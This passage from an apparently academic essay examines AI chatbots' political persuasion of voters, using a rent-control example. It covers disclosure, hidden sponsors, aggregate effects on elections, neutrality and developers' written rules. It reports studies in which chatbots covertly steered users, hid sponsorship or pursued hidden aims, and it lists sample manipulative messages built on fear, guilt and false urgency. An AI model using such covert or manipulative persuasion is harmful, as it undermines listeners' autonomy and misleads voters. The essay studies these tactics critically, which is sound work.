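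Deference is often harmless. Galley's examples are trusting a botanist about how plants respond to heavy metals and a petrol station attendant about the way to the main road. Nobody has time to verify more than a small fraction of what they believe. But Galley thinks deference is a problem for beliefs that shape who we are, such as moral beliefs, because people should reach these by reflecting on the reasons themselves.

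The philosopher Sarah McGrath's distinction between opaque and transparent evidence helps to explain why. An exam question that asks students to prove a theorem is good evidence that the theorem is true, but it is opaque because it doesn't show why, as transparent evidence such as a proof would. A well-informed chatbot's advice to vote "no" is at best opaque evidence that "no" is the right vote. The voter couldn't explain her decision to her mother, or notice if the advice depended on priorities she doesn't share.

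She can reasonably trust a reliable chatbot on whether the measure covers her building, because that is a factual matter. But how much her mother's security should count against the interests of people who will be looking for flats in ten years is partly a moral question, and knowing more economics doesn't give a system the authority to settle it for her. People rightly criticise economists who explain the likely effects of a rent cap and then tell an audience to trust them and vote "no", because they are claiming authority beyond their expertise. An economist does nothing wrong if she says how she would vote, explains which values led her there and takes questions.

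### Whether "use only reasons" is enough

A chatbot that follows a rule to use only reasons could still leave out the best opposing study, overwhelm the voter with statistics, exploit her worry about her mother, flatter her opinions or encourage her to take its word. Mitchell and Douglas list several things that can make influence wrong, including interfering with someone's ability to decide for herself, leading her into mistakes, and treating her as less than a rational equal. A persuader can do all of these with good arguments, so the rule is not enough. It is also too strict, since it might exclude a moving but accurate description of an eviction.

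The rule fails because it applies to each statement separately, whereas these wrongs mostly depend on how the system selects statements. A better rule would require the system to choose statements by their relevance to the listener's decision, and never by how far they are likely to move her towards a particular side. The system would mention the strongest evidence against a conclusion unless the listener knows that she is getting only one side. It would also give her the main considerations first, and the same assessment of the evidence whichever way she leans. Deference needs a further rule requiring the system to separate facts from value judgements and respond to objections.

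People will disagree about what is relevant, as they could in Meiklejohn's town meeting, so developers should adopt this rule for their own products rather than have a council enforce it.

The better rule is also stricter for a general-purpose chatbot than for a canvasser with a campaign badge. The canvasser may leave it to the other side to present its best evidence, because her badge shows listeners which side she is on.

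## What consent and disclosure change

A voter who sees a canvasser's badge expects to hear one side of the argument, and so does a voter who asks for one side. Knowing this helps her judge what she hears, even though the same words might mislead her if she didn't know. A developer therefore needs to know which limits on persuasion a listener can waive and which harms disclosure can prevent.

### Four ways to come across an argument

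The voter in the rent-control example might ask a chatbot for the best case against the measure, or ask what to make of it. A campaign's chatbot might text her. Or the argument might reach her where she can't easily avoid it, for example if her landlord has replaced the repairs phone line with a chatbot that argues against the measure before it will log a leak.

Grimmelmann (2019), in *Listeners' Choices*, treats speech as a problem of matching speakers with listeners, like matching medical students with hospitals. Far more people want to speak than anyone can listen to, and Grimmelmann thinks listeners' choices should usually determine who hears whom, because attention is scarce and nobody can listen to one speaker without ignoring others.

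The two voters who open a chatbot have chosen to listen, but only one of them has chosen to hear advocacy. The voter who gets a text has not yet chosen to listen at all. *Listeners' Choices Online* (Grimmelmann, 2025) distinguishes services where the listener picks the speaker, such as websites, from those where the speaker picks the listener, such as email. People can avoid a website by not visiting it, but may need help avoiding unwanted messages. The essay concerns companies that carry other people's speech, so it applies to a chatbot's own replies only by analogy.

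A campaign doesn't wrong a voter just by sending a first text message. Grimmelmann points out that some listeners are undecided and can't know whether they want to hear a speaker until the speaker has a chance to ask. The US Supreme Court called the "journey from mail box to trash can" an acceptable burden, and deleting a text takes less effort.

Her position changes if she replies "stop". Like Chan, Bhagwat (2025) argues in *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* that speech is a joint activity, so nobody has a right to keep addressing a particular person who has objected. This doesn't apply to a street protest, because silencing it for unwilling listeners would also silence it for willing ones. A campaign's chatbot may text thousands of people, but each conversation is separate, so ending hers doesn't prevent anyone else from hearing from the bot. A law that made the bot stop when she asked would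 therefore be much easier to defend than the council's ban on arguments against the measure.

Bhagwat insists that the listener must make the objection herself, because governments sometimes "manufacture unwilling listeners" to silence speech they dislike. Outside the home, Bhagwat would also have these objections expire after a while so that people can change their minds. Unrequested speech can be valuable, since a voter who heard only what she had asked for might never hear the argument that would have persuaded her.

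The tenant with the leak resembles what American courts call a captive audience, people who can't reasonably avoid a message. The courts have mostly limited this protection to intrusions into the home, although in 1974 the Supreme Court let a city refuse political adverts inside its buses. Alan Chen's reply to Grimmelmann, *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online*, notes that willing listeners' interests sometimes outweigh a captive audience's, particularly if unwilling listeners can easily avoid the speech. But the repairs chatbot could log the leak first and then offer its argument to anyone who wanted it, and willing listeners would lose nothing. Whatever a court would decide, the landlord is using the tenant's need for a repair to make her listen, and labelling the argument wouldn't change that.

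### What a listener can waive

A voter can waive a balanced answer by asking an AI for one side's best case, since she can allow for the slant and ask for the other side in her next message.

The same request for the best case against the measure doesn't waive accuracy, because the voter wants to know what one can truthfully say against it. If two of the twenty claims in the reply are false, she can't allow for them, because she doesn't know which two they are. People do sometimes agree to be deceived, for example at a magic show. Someone preparing for a debate might ask a chatbot to slip in an invented statistic to see whether she catches it, but the exercise fails if she ends up believing it.

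Emotional pressure is a harder case. Suppose a voter has decided how to vote on a ballot measure but keeps putting off posting her ballot, and asks a chatbot to nag her and make her feel guilty. The guilt helps her act on her own judgement, as a gym partner's nagging might. If she is still undecided, she could end up choosing a side because of the guilt rather than her own judgement. She can ask for a harrowing description of what the measure might do to small landlords, but she still needs to know how likely that harm is.

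Consent to persuasion covers only what the person asked for. If a user requests political persuasion about a measure and asks the next day whether it covers her building, she should get a straight answer. Accepting terms of service that mention "partner content" isn't a request for political persuasion either. Grimmelmann observes that people often choose what to hear without knowing what it will contain, and later regret it. That is a reason to read consent narrowly and to let people withdraw it easily.

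The voter also cannot waive other people's complaints. If the case against the measure includes a false accusation of bribery against a councillor, the councillor has a complaint whatever the voter agreed to. In Grimmelmann's example, a bomber and the person telling him where to put the bomb may both be willing participants in the conversation.

### Machine, sponsor and aim

A notice could tell the voter that she is talking to a machine, that the landlords' association is paying for it, or that it has been instructed to change her mind, and each of these facts would correct a different mistake.

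If a listener knows that a machine wrote the text, she won't think that a campaign volunteer is listening to her, or that the "tenant" describing an eviction lived through one. But she doesn't learn from this which side the machine was set up to support.

She learns more from the sponsor's name if she recognises it. She can guess what a landlords' association might leave out, but a group called Homes for Everyone could represent either side. A sponsor might also pay for a fair guide, so the system's aim needs its own disclosure. If she knows that someone chose the arguments for their effect on her vote, she has a reason to look for what is missing.

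Telling her the aim but not the sponsor would still leave out something she could reasonably want to know. Grimmelmann thinks listeners are right to expect speakers to reveal any financial reason for favouring one message over another. The best time to tell her is before the conversation starts, when she can still decide whether to have it.

### A warning about persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, reports two experiments that tested warnings about a chatbot's aim. In the first, 1,992 Americans discussed housing density and zoning with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined four questions about housing policy with a choice between giving $100 to a charity that opposes gentrification or to one that favours zoning reform. In the second, 1,216 Americans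 talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. The chatbots argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle.

Before the conversation, some participants in each experiment read a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Its most direct sentence was "They can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." In the second experiment, another group also read a specific warning that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" (or disagree) with the question they were about to discuss.

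The general warning reduced opinion change by 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and by 3.2 in the second, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. The general and specific warnings together reduced it by 3.5 points, which wasn't detectably better than the general warning alone, perhaps because people could tell within a message or two which side the chatbot was arguing for.

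Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, combining the results of two rather different experiments as percentages. Combining them as points gives a reduction of only about 2 points, compared with an average shift of about 8 points among people who got no warning. The warnings clearly helped, but the size of the effect depends on how the results are combined.

General trust in AI didn't fall significantly, so the warnings don't seem to have made people suspicious of everything. It is less clear whether they made people more discerning. The reduction didn't differ detectably across topics or between factual and emotional appeals. This is consistent with people discounting whatever the chatbot wrote, which is sensible when a persuader has selected the facts. But every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so we can't tell from the results whether the same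 warning would make people discount a balanced summary.

### Noticing a hidden sponsor

People who get no warning often fail to notice that a chatbot is steering them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search engine and others talked to a chatbot using one of five leading models. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", which set the rate at which people would pick sponsored books by chance.

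| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

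The accuracy scores are low mainly because most people noticed no bias, which counted as zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot reported any bias, and only 15% did when the chatbot had instructions to hide it.

The warning and labels made little difference. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could easily be chance, and the two groups took part in separate studies about two weeks apart, which weakens the comparison. One likely reason is that the labels disclosed the payment but not that the chatbots often undersold the other books, by raising doubts about them or describing them flatly. These two behaviors had the strongest association with people choosing a sponsored book. Some models also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

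Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and could reconsider after the researchers explained the experiment. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book then fell by about five percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, so some of them apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

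These results don't show that labels would fail in politics. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others, and a reader who ignored the label risked little. A voter may be more careful about who is trying to influence her. The political warnings did reduce persuasion, but they also described how a model might select its information, which a "Sponsored" label doesn't do.

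### Whether openness makes influence acceptable

If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues hold, telling people about the influence should stop it from being manipulation. The book experiment challenges this view because chatbots told to hide their aim were less persuasive than those without that instruction, so hiding the aim evidently wasn't what made the influence work. A defender could reply that the influence stayed hidden even in the labelled conversations, since most people still didn't see how the chatbot was steering them.

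*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* gives this reply some support. In an experiment with 488 people, a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim gave advice on everyday subjects such as managing money. After its third response, half the participants began to see notices naming its tactics and the hidden incentives behind them. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 for people who saw no notices.

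Such notices would be hard to provide in practice. The researchers made the chatbot record which tactic it planned to use in each reply, and the notices relied on that record. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. A sponsor who wanted to manipulate voters would have no reason to supply an honest record.

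Even perfect disclosure wouldn't fix every wrong. A false deadline is still false after a warning, and seeing through a tactic, as Janice did with her father's guilt trip, doesn't always stop it from working. Disclosure removes the harm only when the harm came from not knowing the message's source or aim and the listener can do something useful with the information.

### The sponsor's argument and the case she asked for

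A voter asks an AI what to make of a rent-control measure and gets an argument that a landlords' association paid for without telling her. This wrongs her even if every sentence is true and the argument is good, because the association hid a fact that would have given her reason to ask what the argument left out or to look for the tenants' side.

A hidden sponsor matters here, even if an argument is equally sound whoever pays for it, because this voter thinks she is getting an assessment. Readers of anonymous pamphlets, which have a long and sometimes honourable history, can see that somebody is arguing for a side. Grimmelmann calls a search engine disloyal if it shows users something other than the results it judges most relevant to them. A chatbot that seems to answer a neutral question while following a sponsor's instructions is disloyal in a similar way.

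A notice at the start that named the association and its aim would correct this particular wrong, because the voter could then treat the reply as a canvasser's pitch and look elsewhere for the other side. It would not be enough to tell her only that a machine wrote the reply, or to disclose the association's role once and then have the chatbot pose as her impartial adviser.

The voter who asks for the strongest case against the measure should get it without a matching case in favour. She has told the chatbot that she already knows those arguments, and adding them would treat her as a poor judge of what she needs. She may be wrong about how much she knows, but the chatbot can let her correct that by offering the other side in one sentence. It should still leave out a study its authors have withdrawn. If she has mentioned her address and the measure exempts her building, the chatbot should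 tell her about the exemption before arguing that the measure would affect her flat.

If the landlords' association secretly pays for the chatbot that answers this request, the wrong is smaller, because she expects only one side. But she asked for the strongest case, and the association may prefer a case that suits landlords. The chatbot might discuss repair costs at length and leave out the harm to future tenants, which could be the better argument against the measure. She should therefore know who is paying even when she has asked for advocacy.

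## One system speaking to millions of listeners

A canvasser who leads with his favourite study at every door may win a few votes, but another canvasser will probably lead with a different study. A chatbot may lead with the same study in millions of conversations. Even if each reply respects its reader's autonomy, the replies together could decide a vote. Because autonomy belongs to individuals, it may not explain what is wrong with this, if anything is. *DeliberationBench* lists a widespread one-sided shift in political support as a separate concern from the loss of individual autonomy.

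### A small push on ten million voters

Suppose the rent-control measure goes to a statewide vote. Sixteen million people vote, and without chatbots the measure would pass by 150,000 votes, just under one percentage point. Ten million of these voters use the same general-purpose chatbot. Its replies about the measure are accurate and cover both sides, but they usually begin with the evidence on neglected repairs. Nobody at the company planned this order, but it makes the average user one percentage point more likely to vote "no".

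As a result, 100,000 people vote "no" instead of "yes". Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 200,000 and the measure fails by 50,000. In general, the chatbot reverses the result if twice the number of users, multiplied by the average shift, exceeds the original margin. Here, any average shift above 0.75 points would reverse the result.

This calculation assumes that all ten million users vote, that the chatbot doesn't affect turnout, that the shift lasts until polling day, and that the campaigns don't respond. The one-point shift matches the estimate that Velez and colleagues got for eight weeks of hidden persuasion, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one. For ten million users, that means anything from 320,000 votes added to the measure's lead to 740,000 taken off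 it. Their chatbot also argued against whatever each participant already believed, so in a real vote many of the shifts would have cancelled out, which wouldn't happen with a chatbot that leans the same way with everybody.

Other assumptions give different results. Users may resist if they think the chatbot is against them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against a participant's party made it 28% less effective at correcting beliefs. Some users may choose a rival chatbot. Perhaps only users who ask about the election shift at all, and Pew's figures suggest that these are about 16% of chatbot users. They might shift further, for example by the 3.5 points that Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* when the researchers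 steered models towards a position.

| Assumption | Votes taken off the measure's lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All ten million users shift by one point | 200,000 | Fails by 50,000 |
| The same, but resistance cuts the shift by 28% | 144,000 | Passes by 6,000 |
| Three million of the users have a rival chatbot that leans equally far towards "yes" | 80,000 | Passes by 70,000 |
| The rival chatbot leans towards "no" as well | 200,000 | Fails by 50,000 |
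| Only the 16% who ask about the election shift, by 3.5 points | 112,000 | Passes by 38,000 |

Competing systems help only if they push people in different directions, and the six models in *DeliberationBench* moved people in similar ways. The original margin affects the outcome even more than these assumptions do. If the measure had been ahead by a million votes, it would have passed in every row.

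It is also unclear whether a chatbot would shift voters' views without being told to persuade them. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three models, none of which had been told to persuade anyone. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points, mostly because neutral voters and Trump supporters moved towards him. But Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect when their models talked about policy issues without steering, and their results rule out even fairly small effects. The two experiments differ in subject and method, and Potter and colleagues used models that are now several generations old.

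### Who has a complaint

If the company put the evidence about repairs first because it wins "no" votes, every user can complain that the company chose what she read for its effect on her vote. Each wrong may be small, but there are ten million of them, and each is a wrong because it violates the user's autonomy as a listener.

The accidental lean is harder to explain this way. Each user got an accurate reply that covered both sides, and some argument had to come first. If none of them has a complaint, adding up their complaints doesn't produce one. (This excuse expires if the company discovers the lean and keeps it because it likes the result.)

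The person with the best complaint may be a tenant who has never used the chatbot. She studied the measure, voted "yes", and lost because of a quirk in how one company's chatbot orders its evidence. Nobody interfered with her beliefs, so her complaint can't rest on her own autonomy as a listener. Scanlon's later theory at least covers her as a bystander.

One might reply that accidents, such as rain on polling day, often decide elections. The shift could even be an improvement. If the evidence about repairs is strong and few voters knew about it, a good chatbot should move people towards "no". So a shift in one direction doesn't show that anything went wrong. To explain what did go wrong, we need a view about how citizens should share power over a joint decision, or what they owe one another when they make it.

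### Power, attention and other people's information

Dawood (2025), in *First Amendment Governance*, argues that political debate should be free of domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defines as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take that person's interests into account. An AI company can therefore dominate voters without using its power, because it could tilt millions of conversations by editing one instruction. Velez and colleagues recount, for example, that in May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

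Dawood adds that citizens have an equality interest in hearing a wide range of views, because money can skew debate towards elite views. Meaningful participation may also require a relatively equal chance to influence an election. A tenants' association that can afford only a few thousand leaflets doesn't have that chance if a company with ten million listeners takes the other side.

Dawood writes about social media platforms, but a chatbot that composes its own answers has at least as much control. It is less clear that an accurate reply interferes with the listener's choice. Dawood's argument is therefore stronger against the company's unchecked power than against its habit of mentioning repairs first. Dawood's proposed remedies, such as transparency rules and a narrow ban on false election speech, mostly target that power. They are modest because American courts would probably strike down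 anything stronger.

Wu (2018), in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, starts from the premise that attention is scarce. American free speech law developed on the assumptions that speech was scarce, that listeners had plenty of time for it, and that the government was the main threat to it. Now speech is easy to produce, and people can suppress a view by burying it under other material. Wu cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly to distract people rather than to argue with critics.

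A chatbot can help with this problem by reading the flood of material so that the voter doesn't have to. But its answer then determines how she spends the few minutes she gives the subject. If she stops after the first paragraph, she considers only the argument about repairs, even though the other side was on the same screen. Wu's targets are cruder, such as fake accounts and harassment, and his main proposal is that law enforcement should pursue them. Still, his point about attention suggests a simple fix for the accidental lean: varying the order of the arguments from one user to the next.

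*On citizens' right to information* (Marciel, 2023) better supports the case of the tenant who never used the chatbot, because it bases that right partly on each citizen's interest in her fellow citizens being well informed. Marciel compares this to parental leave, a right that parents hold but that rests mostly on the interests of their newborn babies. Other voters' decisions affect the tenant's home, and her single vote hardly protects her, so she has a stake in what the chatbot tells those voters.

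On this view, her complaint depends on whether the replies left voters well informed. She can object to conversations she took no part in if they left out a good study showing that rent caps keep older tenants in their homes, but not if they gave everyone a fair account and she still lost. An honest monopoly could therefore satisfy the interest Marciel describes while still dominating voters in Dawood's sense. Marciel assigns the duty to inform citizens to journalists and the state, so extending it to developers assumes that chatbots now do part of the press's job.

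The council could try to exploit this interest by claiming it must protect voters from each other's bad information. But Marciel defends a right to be offered useful information, which gives the council no obvious reason to silence anyone.

### Why full neutrality is out of reach

People who worry about one system's influence often want it to be politically neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. Moderate views are a position too, so the political spectrum has no neutral point. In a debate over capping rent increases at 3%, a chatbot that suggested 6% would disagree with both sides. Silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, since the effects of a reply are uncertain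 and the intentions behind it are hard to know. Training data and human feedback also carry political leanings, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer.

These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but a system can still be more or less neutral. Fisher and colleagues accept this and describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with its own drawbacks.

| Approximation | What the chatbot does when asked about rent control | Main cost |
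|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | The voter learns nothing |
| Avoidance | Gives a related fact without answering | It may confuse her, or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | Sets out all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and the answer gets long |
| Output transparency | Gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | The slant can still influence her |
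| Uniform neutrality | Answers alike whoever asks, and treats similar topics alike | It ignores what this voter needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors the user's own leaning | It reinforces her biases |
| System transparency | Comes with published information about its general leanings | Knowing about a bias doesn't remove its influence |
| Neutrality through diversity | Competes with systems that have other leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse or overload her |

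Two of these approximations conflict when one system has millions of users. Uniform neutrality wouldn't have saved the rent-control measure, because a chatbot that puts repairs first for everyone already treats its users alike. Reflective neutrality could remove much of the shift, since "yes" and "no" voters would each hear their own views back. But this sycophancy would leave every user worse placed to judge. A developer that aimed only to keep the vote totals unchanged could therefore fail every listener.

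### Even-handedness and false balance

Some developers include even-handedness in their written rules. It is a more modest aim than neutrality. An even-handed system gives opposed positions equal quality of argument, effort and respect, but it doesn't have to find a neutral point or leave opinions where they were, and a single reply can argue for one side. One can check for even-handedness by switching the sides. If the chatbot writes a forceful case against the measure for one voter, it should write an equally careful case in favour for another who asks.

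An even-handed chatbot holds both campaigns to the same standard of evidence, so if one makes more false claims, the chatbot will correct that campaign more often. Presenting claims as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one of them is false balance. Suppose one campaign says that the measure would cancel existing leases, and the measure's text plainly says it wouldn't. A chatbot that reports "a debate" about this misleads the voter.

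Fisher and colleagues recognise the danger of what they call "both-sidesism", and note that strict neutrality could require a system to include worse information. The difficulty is deciding what is settled. The text of the measure is usually settled, so a chatbot can state it directly. For forecasts of how many landlords would sell, which may not be settled, it can give the range of serious estimates. How to weigh current tenants against future ones is a question of values that no study can settle, so the chatbot can set out the competing considerations. Partisans will sometimes dispute whether a question is settled, uncertain or one of values. A developer can publish its reasons and correct its mistakes, which is safer than letting the council decide.

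### The case for competing partisan systems

Even if every chatbot were even-handed, together they might still narrow public debate. If a handful of companies give everyone similar summaries, based on similar ideas of which views are reasonable, an argument they all leave out becomes hard to find, though it may later turn out to be right. Such an omission would affect both what information people can get and what they perceive as fact. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, told the journalist Ruth Green that AI increasingly shapes both.

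The alternative is to let partisan systems compete, as partisan newspapers do. Fisher and colleagues trace this approach to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1919 that the best test of truth is an idea's success in competition with others. A voter could ask a socialist chatbot and a libertarian one about the measure and compare their answers. Each chatbot's maker would have a reason to find the other's mistakes, and no single company could sway the whole electorate.

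This would serve listeners better only if they used more than one system, or at least knew which way theirs leaned. Fisher and colleagues note that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so many voters might pick a chatbot that agrees with them and use no other. New systems also cost money, which gives landlords an advantage over tenants. And rival chatbots can cancel out each other's effect on the vote totals without informing anybody. In the version of the example with a rival chatbot, most of the shift disappears, but seven million people have heard a reply that leans one way and three million have heard one that leans the other.

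None of these studies compared voters who had competing partisan chatbots with voters who had only even-handed ones, so the case for either depends more on argument than on evidence. A mixture seems best. A general-purpose chatbot should be even-handed because its users haven't chosen a side, while openly partisan ones let voters find what it leaves out. A law requiring every chatbot to be neutral would ban the partisan ones.

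### What individual autonomy can't support

Respect for each listener is enough to make it wrong for an AI system to choose arguments by the votes they win, mirror a user's opinions when she wants an assessment, or present false balance. It also supports giving her a one-sided case when she asks for one. These conclusions don't depend on how many users the system has or whether they live in a democracy.

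Asking a developer to look for an accidental lean across millions of fair replies requires a premise beyond each listener's autonomy, perhaps that citizens should have roughly equal influence over a joint decision, or that each has a claim to a well-informed electorate. Without such a premise, the tenant who never used the chatbot has no complaint. The objection to a company that could sway an election but never tries also depends on such a premise, as does much of the case for rival systems. Meiklejohn would have accepted it, since he valued free speech for the sake of self-government. Dawood treats autonomy itself as serving democracy. A theory like Baker's, which starts from each person's authority over herself, would have to add the premise.

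The premise supports checks by developers, published information about a system's leanings, and efforts to keep one company from reaching everybody, but it doesn't entitle the state to correct the result. A council that learned its measure had lost 100,000 votes because of chatbots would have a strong motive to call their lean a threat to democracy, but it would probably say nothing if the measure had gained those votes.

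## Turning the principle into written limits

Telling a chatbot to respect listener autonomy achieves little unless somebody also writes down what that involves. A written rule should be clear enough that reviewers mostly agree on whether a given reply about rent control broke it, and that the system can apply it to ballot measures its designers never thought of. Any rule that clear will be cruder than the duty behind it. It will forbid some replies that wrong nobody and permit some that wrong voters, so its drafters have to decide which kind of mistake they prefer.

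### From a definition to eight cues

One of the most detailed attempts is *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues. They call an output rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is also likely to influence someone in these ways, but it differs in its method and its effect on their decision-making. A chatbot therefore doesn't break a rule against manipulation merely by changing many people's minds.

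El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because many conversations contain both. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and also shame a client about his body. A reviewer therefore has to examine each persuasive move separately. El-Sayed and colleagues sort these moves into six mechanisms and rank them by their risk of process harm, which is the wrong done by the way a system influences someone. Outcome harm results from the person's changed belief or action.

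| Mechanism | Risk of process harm | What it could look like in the rent-control example |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | The chatbot poses as a tenant who lost her flat |
| Manipulative strategies | Higher | It exaggerates the danger of eviction |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Intermediate | It claims to lie awake worrying about renters |
| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | It praises the voter's good sense before asking for a "no" vote |
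| Alteration of the choice environment | Intermediate | It mentions only the measure's costs |
| Personalisation | Lower | It begins with older tenants because she has mentioned her mother |

Limits on the process of persuasion suit politics. People who disagree about rent control will disagree about whether a "no" vote does harm, but both campaigns can agree that a chatbot shouldn't pose as an evicted tenant. El-Sayed and colleagues likewise argue that people dispute the harm in manipulation itself less than they dispute some harmful outcomes. They add that technology companies have mostly written rules about outcomes, such as bans on content that encourages self-harm.

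El-Sayed and colleagues invite argument about the ranking. Cherry-picking ends up in the middle because they class it as a way of altering the choice environment, but for a voter it may be worse than flattery, which she can at least notice and discount. Still, they treat arguments in technical language that the listener can't follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, a problem that a rule to "use only reasons" would miss.

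*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* built on this framework to produce something a reviewer can count. Its researchers look for manipulative cues, which are identifiable moves in a message. There are eight, and a chatbot arguing against the rent-control measure might use them like this:

- Appeal to fear: "You and your mother will be on the street by spring", when few tenants elsewhere lost their homes.
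- Appeal to guilt: "After all she did for you, you would gamble with her home?"
- Othering and maligning: "The people behind this measure hate anyone who has worked for what they own."
- Doubt about her surroundings: "The city's guide is lying to you, and so are your friends."
- Doubt about her own perception: "You only think your rent went up a lot. You're confused."
- False promise: "If this fails, your landlord will cut your rent."
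- Social conformity pressure: "Everyone in your building is voting no. Do you want to be the odd one out?"
- False urgency or scarcity: "You have to decide tonight", when the vote is three weeks away.

Whether some of these are manipulative depends on facts outside the conversation. If voting really ends tonight, for example, the last message is useful. A cue suggests manipulation, but somebody still has to check.

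A bigger gap in the list is that none of the eight cues covers one-sided selections of true facts, arguments the system chose using the voter's profile, or hidden sponsors. A developer whose only rule was to avoid the cues would allow all three. The same rule would allow a chatbot to persuade people by making more claims than they can check, as some of the most persuasive chatbots did in experiments.

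### Political opinions and requests for one side

The companies that make general-purpose chatbots have written broader rules. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. This rule would spare the voter advocacy she didn't ask for, but taken literally it would also stop the chatbot from convincing her that the measure doesn't cancel her lease. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put more weight on intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

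By October 2025, OpenAI had a rule that the model must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own (OpenAI, 2025). Steering included concealing relevant facts, emphasising them selectively and refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI's stated reason was that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and identity. Scanlon gave a similar reason in 1972 for restraining governments, but OpenAI applies it to its own product.

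The same version told the model to present the strongest arguments for each position, and to divide its attention according to how widely people accept each one and how well the evidence supports it. These two standards can conflict, as when most residents believe that rent caps lower rents across a city but most of the research suggests they don't. Going by the evidence better serves the voter's interest in judging well, at least on factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the version generally told the model to give context without taking a stance, but to plainly condemn slavery and genocide.

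On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Objectivity is still the default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it. So a voter who asks for the best case against the measure should get it, but one who only sounds sceptical should get an objective assessment.

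Loaded questions test this rule. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes a user asking why the country is funding "racist border militarization". OpenAI wants ChatGPT to cover the different viewpoints without acting as if it shares the user's framing.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, and it may politely decline to share its view if asked. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people dislike the answer. On request, it should make the strongest case for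 a position in terms that its supporters would recognise. Google has similar guidance for its Gemini app, which should offer several points of view on divisive subjects unless the user wants a particular one.

All three companies would therefore give the voter the one-sided case she asked for. They differ more in the kind of document they write. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. An outsider can more easily show that a reply broke a rule than that it showed poor character, but relying on character may work better against a method that nobody thought to list. Anthropic's guidance on manipulation has some of both. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is nearly the standard that the eviction reply fails. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign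 if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This test could catch hidden tactics that no one has invented yet, but it would miss an open guilt trip like the one Janice's father used.

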